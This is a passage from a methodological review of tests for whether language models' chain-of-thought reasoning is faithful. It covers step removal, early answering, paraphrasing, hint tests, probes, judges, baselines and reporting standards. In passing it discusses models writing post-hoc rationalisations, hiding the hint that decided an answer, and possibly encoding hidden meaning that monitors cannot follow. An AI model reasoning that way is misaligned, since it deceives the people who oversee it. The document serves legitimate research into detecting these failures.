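- score = (1/T) × Σ |P(a | C) − P(a | C without step i)|

A high score means that the answer depends on many of the steps, which should indicate faithfulness. When low scores were used to identify unfaithful chains, the AUROC was 0.349 (95% interval 0.305 to 0.389). Unfaithful chains therefore tended to score higher than faithful ones, and reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.651.

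Knowing only that the answer was wrong did better than that, at 0.696. This isn't a usable detector, because it needs the answer key, but it sets a useful standard. It works because the annotators found unfaithful reasoning much more often behind wrong answers:

| | Unfaithful | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 233 | 281 |
| Correct answer | 107 | 682 |

We can check the figure from these counts, which cover all four models. For a yes/no signal, ties earn half credit, and the AUROC reduces to a simple formula:

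- share of unfaithful chains with wrong answers = 233 / 340 = 0.685
- share of faithful chains with wrong answers = 281 / 963 = 0.292
- AUROC = ½ + (0.685 − 0.292) / 2 ≈ 0.70

The counts aren't stable. The original paper reported 204 unfaithful and 189 faithful chains with wrong answers, and 185 and 605 with correct ones. On those counts, the same formula gives only 0.64. *Two Regimes* acknowledges that the labels changed a good deal between versions, and it couldn't rerun its other tests on the old labels. The benchmark's documentation had also swapped the codes for correct and wrong answers, so anyone who relied on it would have reversed the groups. The maintainers have since corrected it.

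A model judge was the only method that detected unfaithful chains better than checking whether the final answer was wrong. GPT-4o-mini was given the question and the chain, but not the correct answer, and rated the chain's unfaithfulness from 0 to 100. Its AUROC was 0.782, compared with 0.703 for the wrong-answer check on the same chains.

### Correct and wrong answers separately

A detector can get a good overall AUROC just by noticing which answers look wrong. The judge's ratings did partly track this, with an AUROC of 0.684 for predicting wrong answers. *Two Regimes* therefore split the chains by whether the answer was correct:

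| Signal | All | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal, as intended | 0.349 | 0.470 | 0.333 |
| Number of steps in the chain | 0.575 | 0.547 | 0.622 |
| Number of unsupported steps | 0.569 | 0.541 | 0.626 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.782 | 0.679 | 0.830 |

The judge's row covers 1,303 chains from all four models. The other rows cover the 633 chains that have a step-removal score, all from Llama and Qwen.

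None of the computed signals was reliably better than guessing on wrong answers. Some were moderately useful on correct answers, but the count of unsupported steps mostly measured length, and the share of unsupported steps, which adjusts for length, was no better than chance. The step-removal score was furthest from chance on correct answers, but in the wrong direction.

The judge also did worse on wrong answers, and its score of 0.679 there overstates how well it did, because it scored only 0.60 to 0.66 on each model's chains taken separately. By subject, it reached 0.88 on algebra but only 0.60 to 0.64 on the other three. A judge like this could help someone pick out suspicious algebra, but it's a weak guide to whether a wrong answer about facts or biology came from an honest mistake.

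### Why the score might run backwards

*Two Regimes* suggests that a model which has actually solved a problem can rebuild a deleted step and still reach its answer, so its reasoning is scored as unfaithful. A chain written to justify an answer fixed beforehand may no longer lead to that answer when a step is deleted, so it gets a high score. On this account, the test measures how closely the answer depends on the text, and people judge the low-scoring reasoning to be more faithful.

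The average scores support the first half of this:

| Answer | Label | Average step-removal score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Faithful | 0.230 |
| Correct | Unfaithful | 0.405 |
| Wrong | Faithful | 0.371 |
| Wrong | Unfaithful | 0.397 |

Three of the groups have similar results. The exception is the group of correct answers with faithful reasoning. In that group, the model could probably often reach the answer with any one step missing, which fits the earlier link between being able to answer without the reasoning and relying on it less.

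The second half is less convincing because it contradicts the original reasoning behind such tests. By that reasoning, a post-hoc chain should get a low score, since its answer stays the same after the deletion.

The model's uncertainty would explain the pattern more simply. When a model is unsure, its answer probabilities move more after any deletion. It may also write the kind of text that annotators mark as unfaithful, with jumps, reversals and thin reasons. Larger probability shifts and unfaithful labels would then occur together even if neither reflected the order in which the model reached its answer. The audit adjusted for chain length, which barely changed the result, but not for how confidently the model answered without reasoning. Comparing chains with similar confidence before reasoning would test both explanations with fairly little work.

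The audit repeated the result with labels that needed no annotator. It took maths problems that a model had got wrong, added a hint in which the user guessed the correct answer, and kept the chains that switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. It compared these with chains from problems the model had solved without help. The step-removal score again tended to rank the unfaithful chains as more faithful, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. But this design puts the harder problems in the unfaithful group, so a difference in difficulty would produce the same result. *Two Regimes* accepts that the experiment is more a repeat of the same mechanism than independent evidence. Llama also solved 59% of the supposedly hint-dependent problems on one further attempt without the hint, so the labels are noisy.

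The audit cites a 2026 paper by Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva that also reports a reversal, with AUROCs below 0.5 for related perturbation tests on cases with constructed labels.

### What a reader can know about the model

Shen and colleagues use visible signs in the text as a practical substitute for the model's internal reasoning, which nobody can observe. Their annotators read the question, the chain and the answer, so they can spot a contradiction or a missing step but can't see what the network computed. They would have every reason to accept Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, even though the model computed the sum differently.

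One of the audit's hint cases has the same problem. Llama first answered E to an algebra question, but after a hint it wrote a coherent derivation of B that never mentioned the hint. The only evidence that this chain of thought is unfaithful is the earlier answer, which an annotator wouldn't see.

Readers can also make the opposite error. In one published example, a model is asked what "coma" originally stood for. It says that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep, that its meaning has stayed much the same, and that it therefore never stood for "cessation of motor activity". The annotators marked this as unfaithful because the model had supposedly reversed its earlier reasoning without explanation. It's hard to find that reversal in the text, and even harder to see how we could learn from the label what happened inside the network.

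The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had the same text as the annotators, and its instructions described much the same faults, including rationalising a fixed answer and steps that don't support the conclusion. Its score of 0.782 therefore shows that it can partly reproduce their reading of the text, but we would need a different kind of label to show that it can detect how a model reached an answer. Correctness may have influenced the annotators too, since they were experts and could often tell when an answer was wrong.

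The labels may still be connected to something inside the models. The audit trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the labels from each model's internal activity. On wrong answers, the Llama probe reached an AUROC of about 0.67, while the Qwen probe didn't predict the labels reliably. On correct answers, the Qwen probe worked, with an AUROC of 0.70, but the Llama result wasn't statistically significant. The probes used activity from each model as it reread its finished chain, so they may have responded to features of the text rather than the process that produced it.

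Probes trained on other labels give a further check. The audit gave seven models the correct answer to maths problems and asked for a convincing derivation, which produces rationalisations. Probes could distinguish these from genuine solutions in all seven models. But the Llama probe's average AUROC was 0.431 against the human labels on wrong answers. A Llama probe trained on the unacknowledged hints scored 0.616 on the same labels, and the equivalent Qwen probe scored 0.484. A detector that works on requested rationalisations may therefore fail on the chains that people label unfaithful, and the human labels and the hint labels overlap only partly.

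Researchers could estimate how often careful annotators mistake a convincing chain for a faithful one by mixing chains with a known hidden cause into the set, without identifying them to the annotators. The estimate would be the share of these chains that annotators marked as faithful.

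## When two results can be compared

Even a well-validated test gives scores that mean different things if researchers run it differently. Suppose an edit changes 20 of 100 answers: 10 from right to wrong, 6 from wrong to right, and 4 from one wrong answer to another. Counting every changed answer, the flip rate is 20%, but accuracy falls by only 4 points. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), which rewords maths problems, counts a flip only when a right answer becomes wrong, which would make the rate 10%.

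### What the main tests count

The table compares ten of the tests described so far. The last column gives the result that the researchers take as a sign of reliance or faithfulness.

| Test | Edit | Does the model rewrite the rest? | What counts as a change | Cases counted | Sign of reliance or faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering, Lanham and colleagues | cut after each sentence | no | different answer | all chains | more changes |
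| Adding mistakes, Lanham and colleagues | one sentence | yes | different answer | all chains, even if the edit contains no error | more changes |
| Paraphrasing, Lanham and colleagues | opening sentences | yes | lower accuracy or a different answer | all chains | fewer changes |
| Adding mistakes, Resck and colleagues | one word | no | fall in the answer's log-probability | outputs with reasoning and a readable answer | larger fall |
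| Step deletion, Basu and Chakraborty | one sentence | no, but it can reason again in the new request | different answer | chains with at least two steps | more changes |
| Corrupted step, Jia and Mu | one step | yes | wrong final answer | chains that were correct | more wrong answers |
| Inserted options, Xiong and colleagues | false list of options | yes | different conclusion | all drafts | a change if the model accepts the list, none if it rejects it |
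| Resampling, Macar and colleagues | one sentence | yes | different mix of outcomes | rollouts where the new sentence has a different meaning | larger shift |
| Hints, Young | the prompt | yes, all of it | switch to the hinted answer | switches only | more acknowledgements |
| Unlearning, Tutek and colleagues | the weights | no, it answers without reasoning | different answer after forgetting any one step | questions answered alike with and without reasoning | more changes |

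The choice of which cases to count can affect a comparison as much as the choice of edit. Suppose that, out of 100 hints each, model X follows 5 and acknowledges 1 of those, while model Y follows 50 and acknowledges 25. Y acknowledges a larger share of the hints it follows (50% against 20%), but it also follows more hints without acknowledging them (25 against 4).

Edits that don't apply to every question create a similar problem. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested 14 models on medical questions with up to 30 kinds of edit, some to the reasoning and some to the question. Their edits to a patient's age or sex applied to 87% of the questions in one exam dataset, MedQA, but to only 3% to 30% of those in the other datasets. They leave questions that an edit couldn't change out of its flip rate. If an edit applies to 10 questions in 100 and changes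 5 answers, the flip rate is 50% under this rule and 5% without it. The rule is sensible, but the rates for two datasets can then cover very different kinds of question.

### One name, several tests

Later studies adapted the four edits from 2023 in ways that change what the scores mean. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) used three of them to test whether further training on specialised data makes models rely less on their reasoning. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (Mousavi, Jain and colleagues, 2025) applied all four to two models that answer questions about sound recordings.

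| Study | Where the reasoning stops | What the paraphrase covers | Meaning of a changed answer after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | after every sentence, starting from none | the opening, then the model writes the rest | less faithful |
| Lobo and colleagues | after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps | the last steps | less faithful |
| Mousavi and colleagues | progressively earlier, cutting from the end | the reasoning text | less faithful |
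| Xu and colleagues | after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, then the model continues | the reasoning text, then the model continues | less faithful |
| Resck and colleagues | after the first third | the first three quarters, then the model writes the rest | more reliant |

The version by Xu and colleagues differs most from the original early-answering test. Their models continue from the shortened reasoning and can write the missing steps again before answering, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the model had settled on it early. Xu and colleagues also count a chain as committed early if the answer stays the same after at least one of the three cuts. If each cut independently left the answer unchanged 60% of the time, 94% of chains would count.

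Lobo and colleagues wanted a score for each question, not just for a whole dataset. They look for the first step i, out of N, after which the model gives its final answer:

- faithful share of the reasoning = i / N

If a model writes five steps and first gives its final answer after step 2, the share is 0.4. The search starts at step 1, so a model that ignores its reasoning still scores 1/N on an N-step chain, which is 0.5 for two steps and 0.1 for ten. A model could therefore seem to become less faithful just by writing more steps. A lucky match also ends the search, even if the answer changes at the next step. Their main results avoid both problems by reporting how often the answer matches at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. But these three points don't include the answer with no reasoning, so a reader can't calculate an AOC from them.

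The filler test has changed too. Lanham and colleagues measured whether the model was more accurate with dots than with no reasoning. Mousavi and colleagues replace the reasoning with placeholder Latin, 5% at a time, and measure whether the answer stays the same. They would take a stable answer as a sign that the model benefits from the extra processing time. But a model that can answer without reasoning would also keep its answer, so this version needs a comparison without filler.

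Paraphrasing causes the most confusion because studies disagree about whether a changed answer is a good result. Resck and colleagues treat their paraphrases as damage to the text, so a changed answer counts as evidence that the model relies on its chain of thought. Their paraphrases changed 16% of answers, twice as many as their planted mistakes did. The paraphrases also altered much more of the text. Their median similarity to the original was 0.68 to 0.82, depending on the language, compared with at least 0.99 for the mistakes. On knowledge questions, both edits changed more answers in languages with less training text. The 2023 reading counts a changed answer as faithful after a planted mistake but unfaithful after a paraphrase, so those languages would be more faithful on the mistake test and less faithful on the paraphrase test.

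These reasons aren't conclusive. The similarity score compares characters, and the prompt asked for "distinctly different words", so even a perfect paraphrase would score low. The two tests could also disagree because answers in those languages are less stable. But even if these reasons are wrong, Resck and colleagues' more cautious claim still holds, that all their edits measure how far the answer depends on the specific text. The position of the paraphrase also matters. Lobo and colleagues reword the last steps, which usually state the answer, so models should keep their answers more often in this test than in one that rewords the opening.

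### Subtracting changes due to chance

Some answers change even when the researcher edits nothing. Here are two imaginary models:

| | Answers changed after the edit | Answers changed on a plain rerun | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 12% | 8 points |
| Model B | 15% | 2% | 13 points |

Model A has the higher flip rate, but once we subtract the changes on reruns, the edit seems to have affected model B more.

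Simple subtraction is only a rough correction, because some of the answers that the edit would have changed may have changed by chance anyway. If chance and the edit act independently, the formula used for the unlearning controls, (F − C) / (1 − C), gives 9.1% for A and 13.3% for B. The order is the same, but the independence assumption may be wrong. Model A's 8 points are also a net figure, since the edit can prevent changes as well as cause them. If it prevented 5 changes per 100 cases, it must have caused 13 others, which equals model B's net figure.

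The samples also need to be large. If each of the four rates comes from 200 questions and we treat them as independent, the gap between 13 and 8 points has a 95% interval from about −4 to 14, so the true order could easily be reversed. With 1,000 questions, the interval is about 1 to 9.

### Comparing an edit with a harmless one

Plain reruns show only part of a model's instability. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), at most 2.7% of cases ever changed when the researchers repeated identical prompts. Of two models hosted by Groq, the larger was less stable on these reruns, but the smaller was less stable when the researchers reworded the prompts without changing the request. In other settings, variation between reruns accounts for nearly all the changes. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports that reordering the answer options changed a closed model's answer about as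 often as asking the same question again.

A harmless edit is therefore a useful second control. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they only reworded one sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%. They also used two Llama models to test 24 combinations of model, edit and medical decision. In 14 of these, the edit had more effect than plain reruns, but in 12 of those 14 its effect wasn't significantly larger than that of a paraphrase.

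The harmless edit should be about the same size as the main edit. When Yang and colleagues reworded 5% of the tokens in a medical case, one model changed its advice about managing the problem at home 6% of the time, compared with 14% when they reworded 60%. They therefore make each paraphrase change the same share of tokens as the main edit.

An edit that changes the answer no more often than a paraphrase may still have an effect. A paraphrase can slightly alter the meaning, and the Llama tests used only 100 cases, so they could miss a small effect. A flip rate can also miss a consistent shift in one direction. Yang and colleagues swapped genders in short biographies and asked Qwen3-32B whether each person was a professor or a nurse. The flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than for paraphrases, but changing the person from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by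 about 0.5, which cuts the odds by about 40%. For planted mistakes, a researcher could count how often the answer changes to the one the mistake implies, and compare this with how often the model gives that answer on reruns.

#### A composite score

Xu and colleagues combine real and harmless edits in one score. If D is the flip rate for edits that change clinical content and P is the rate for edits that shouldn't matter, then:

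- composite = ½ × D + ½ × (1 − P) = 0.5 + (D − P) / 2

This score is the difference between the two flip rates, rescaled so that 0.5 means both kinds of edit had the same effect. BioMistral-7B changed 1% of its answers after edits to clinical content and Meditron-7B changed 44%, but both scored 0.50 because each model changed about as many answers after the other kind of edit. A composite like this is hard to interpret unless the study also reports both flip rates.

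A score near 0.5 isn't good evidence of unfaithful reasoning either. Two doctors reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so a model that noticed the edit would usually have been right to keep its answer. Xu and colleagues therefore prefer a measure that also checks whether the model's new reasoning mentions the edit. When the edit changed clinical content, the new reasoning didn't mention it and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases.

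#### Random text of the same size

*ICE* uses random selections of words as its control. It mainly tests explanations that pick out the most important words in an input. In the phrase "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", the explanation picks "gorgeous" and "seductive". Basu and Chakraborty delete the other words and measure how much of the model's confidence in a positive review remains, then repeat this with 50 random selections of the same size. The explanation's words preserve more confidence than 46 of the 50, a win rate of 92%.

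The random baseline in ICE corrects for the damage that any deletion does. Basu and Chakraborty also applied ICE to reasoning steps and compared it with an older score that has no such baseline. The two scores led to different conclusions in 53 of 120 combinations of model, task and measure, and in 49 of those only the older score was favourable.

The result still depends on the kind of edit. Replacing the other words in the film review instead of deleting them lowered the win rate from 92% to 68%. For one Llama model on another task, the win rate fell from 86.4% to 42.6%.

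A win rate also doesn't show whether the reasoning matters as a whole. If the answer depends equally on every step, the chosen steps will beat random ones only about half the time. The published formula counts ties as losses, so a score with few possible values, such as whether the answer flips, can give a win rate below 50% even when the chosen steps are no worse than the others.

### The mix of tasks and edits

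An average also depends on which tasks go into it. The 2023 model had early-answering AOCs of 0.44 on AQuA and 0.26 on LogiQA, an average of 0.35. On OpenBookQA and ARC Easy it had 0.07 and 0.02, an average of 0.045. With the same model and test, a study that took 80% of its questions from the first pair of tasks would report about 0.29, and one that took 20% from that pair would report about 0.11. Someone who saw only these averages could easily think the studies had tested different models. Researchers can avoid this by reporting each task separately or by weighting the tasks the same way for every model.

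The mix of weak and strong edits has a similar effect. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to rate edits from 0 (no real interference with the reasoning) to 3 (clear support for a different answer). Gemini rated more than half of the mistakes planted by Tutek and colleagues as 0 or 1. For most models, it rated fewer than a tenth as 3. If a model changes 5% of its answers after weak edits and 60% after strong ones, its flip rate will be 10.5% when a tenth of the edits are strong and 32.5% when half are.

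Comparing the original text with the edited one isn't enough to judge how strong an edit is. For edits to the reasoning, Gemini's ratings of strength had a correlation of 0.89 with a human annotator's, while a standard measure of the difference in meaning had a correlation of −0.06. Changing bacon from a meat to a vegetable changes the meaning a lot, but it may be irrelevant to the question.

With these ratings, the researchers subtracted the flip rate at strength 0 from the flip rate at strength 3. The results for two Llama models on ARC Challenge, in percentage points, depended on what they had edited:

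| Model | Edits to the reasoning | Edits to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70.7 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 24.7 | 68.5 |

The smaller model reacts more appropriately than the larger one to edits in its reasoning, but less appropriately to edits in the question. The researchers therefore recommend comparing models only within one type of edit.

### One model on several tasks

A researcher needs to use the same edit, scoring method and sampling settings for both tasks to claim that a model relies more on its reasoning in algebra than in science. The number of answer options should also match, because two random answers agree half the time with two options and a fifth of the time with five.

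Chain length matters because deleting one sentence removes half of a two-sentence chain but only a tenth of a ten-sentence one. Comparing chains of equal length solves this, but it can bias the sample. If harder tasks produce longer chains, the matched set will contain the easiest questions from the hard task and the hardest from the easy one. It's best to report both the matched and unmatched results.

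Accuracy is harder to match. If we keep only questions that the model gets right both with and without reasoning, removing the whole chain can never change the answer, so we exclude much of the reliance that early answering measures. This selection works better for tests that plant mistakes in the reasoning, since a planted mistake can still make a right answer wrong.

Without any matching, accuracy can limit the flip rate. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, the flip rate for reordered options can't exceed K(1 − A), where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. With four options and 90% accuracy, the limit is 40%. But even among four-option results where this limit had no effect, the flip rate still fell as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.88). Dividing the flip rate by this limit therefore wouldn't remove the link with accuracy, and division can create misleading links, as it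 did in the normalised scores for model size.

### Several models under one protocol

Researchers comparing models must choose whose reasoning to edit. Having each model continue its own text is closer to normal use, but differences in length and style then affect the scores. Using the same text for every model removes those differences, but that text is off-policy for at least some of the models.

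The sampling settings should be the same for every model. Suppose one of two options has a probability of 0.7 both before and after a harmless edit. If the model always picks the more probable option, the answer never changes. If it samples, the two answers differ 42% of the time. Lanham and colleagues sampled their chains, while Resck and colleagues always took the most probable token and used one chain per question. In hint tests, the same judge also has to score every model, because judges can rank the models differently.

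Comparing models on the same questions gives more precise results. Suppose we edit the reasoning for 500 questions and get these counts:

| | Model B's answer changes | Model B's answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's answer changes | 50 | 60 |
| Model A's answer stays the same | 40 | 350 |

The flip rates are 22% for A and 18% for B. If we treat them as rates from separate sets of questions, the 4-point difference has a 95% interval from about −1 to 9. If we pair the two models' results on each question, only the 100 questions on which the models differ contribute to the difference, and the interval is about 0.1 to 7.9.

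Pairing also protects a comparison when the two results have usable answers to different questions. Resck and colleagues found that, for planted mistakes, the effect of language on reliance differed by −0.17 between knowledge and reasoning questions. This difference shrank to −0.11 when they compared each question only with itself across languages, and to −0.10 when they kept only correct answers. It barely changed when they controlled for the length of the reasoning (−0.16).

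Several edits of one question provide less evidence than edits of several questions. A bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data to see how much a result varies, can account for this if it draws whole questions with all their edits. Seven of the 14 models tested by Xu and colleagues were slightly more accurate after edits to their reasoning, but only two of these gains were statistically significant in a bootstrap over questions.

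### Numbers from different papers

The absolute scores in two papers are comparable only if the papers match on every column of the first table and use the same questions, prompts, sampling settings and program for reading the answers. This is rare outside direct replications.

Using the same test doesn't by itself make two results comparable. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the early-answering AOC and the filler test to evaluate a new method for making models rely on their reasoning. The method trains models to follow the written reasoning and blocks the answer from drawing directly on the question. The paper reports an average relative improvement of 37% over the strongest alternatives. A relative figure gives little information about the level of reliance, since a rise from 0.05 to 0.07 and a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 are both gains of 40%. The method can also raise the score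 in a way that ordinary training can't. If the block stays in place when the researchers remove the reasoning, the model has almost nothing left to answer from, so its AOC should rise even if its reasoning describes the process no better than before.

Rankings can sometimes be compared when absolute scores can't, provided the papers share several models or tasks and a high score means the same thing in each. Early answering and adding mistakes ranked the eight tasks in the 2023 study in almost the same order, although the two tests gave different AOCs. But the two Llama models above swapped order when the researchers edited the question instead of the reasoning, so comparing rankings from different types of edit requires more caution.

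If the papers have no models or tasks in common, we can compare only the direction of a difference within each. For example, one paper might find that planted mistakes change more answers on hard maths than on easy maths, and another that cutting the reasoning short changes more answers on hard science questions than on easy ones. Together they would support the idea that models rely more on their reasoning when a task is hard, but we couldn't say in which subject the effect was larger. It helps to first restate each score plainly, such as "the answer changed more often". Otherwise two papers with the same paraphrasing result could seem to contradict each other.

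### Evidence for a general claim

No single measure supports the broad claim that a model's reasoning is faithful, because early answering, filler tokens, paraphrasing and hints each test for a different way reasoning text can be unfaithful.

These failures can occur separately. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning that didn't acknowledge a hint tended to be longer than reasoning that did. It would be risky to conclude that shorter reasoning is generally more faithful, because a model trained to be brief might learn to pack hidden meaning into fewer words. Shorter reasoning would then score as less faithful on a measure of hidden information. This hypothetical case shows why claims about faithfulness should specify the measure used.

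Concentrating on hidden codes can miss unfaithful reasoning, and so can measuring monitorability instead of faithfulness. Hidden codes matter because they would let a model reason at length without anyone being able to follow it, but text with no code in it can still omit the hint that decided the answer. Monitorability can miss a false motive, because someone might correctly predict an action from the reasoning that gives that motive.

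Averaging all the tests isn't a good solution either. If a model scores 90% on three tests and 10% on acknowledging hints, the average of 70% hides the failure. This could happen with the audio models that Mousavi and colleagues tested. Their answers depended heavily on the written reasoning, and paraphrasing hardly affected them. But when the researchers replaced the recordings with silence, one model's reasoning on the MMAU benchmark still scored 3.65 out of 5 for similarity to what it had written about the real recordings, so it was apparently describing sounds it couldn't have heard.

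A claim about faithfulness is more useful if it states what the reasoning will be used for and cites tests relevant to that use. Steering a model by editing its reasoning requires evidence that its answers depend heavily on that reasoning, while detecting outside influence requires hint tests with realistic cues. A developer whose claim covers both uses should report every relevant result, including the worst, because a good score on one test doesn't make up for a failure on another.

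### What a study should report

- The exact edit, with examples, and how often it worked as intended.
- Whether the model could still see the question, and whether it could write new reasoning before it answered.
- What counted as a changed answer, and how the study treated blank or unreadable replies.
- How many cases it excluded, and why, for each model and task.
- Accuracy with and without reasoning, the number of answer options and the length of the chains.
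- The sampling settings, and the flip rates for plain reruns and for a harmless edit of similar size.
- Separate results for each task, with confidence intervals that treat all edits of one question as a group.
- Which result counts as faithful, and whether the claim is about reliance or about how accurately the text describes the model's reasoning.
- The raw replies and the results for each question, so that other researchers can score them again.
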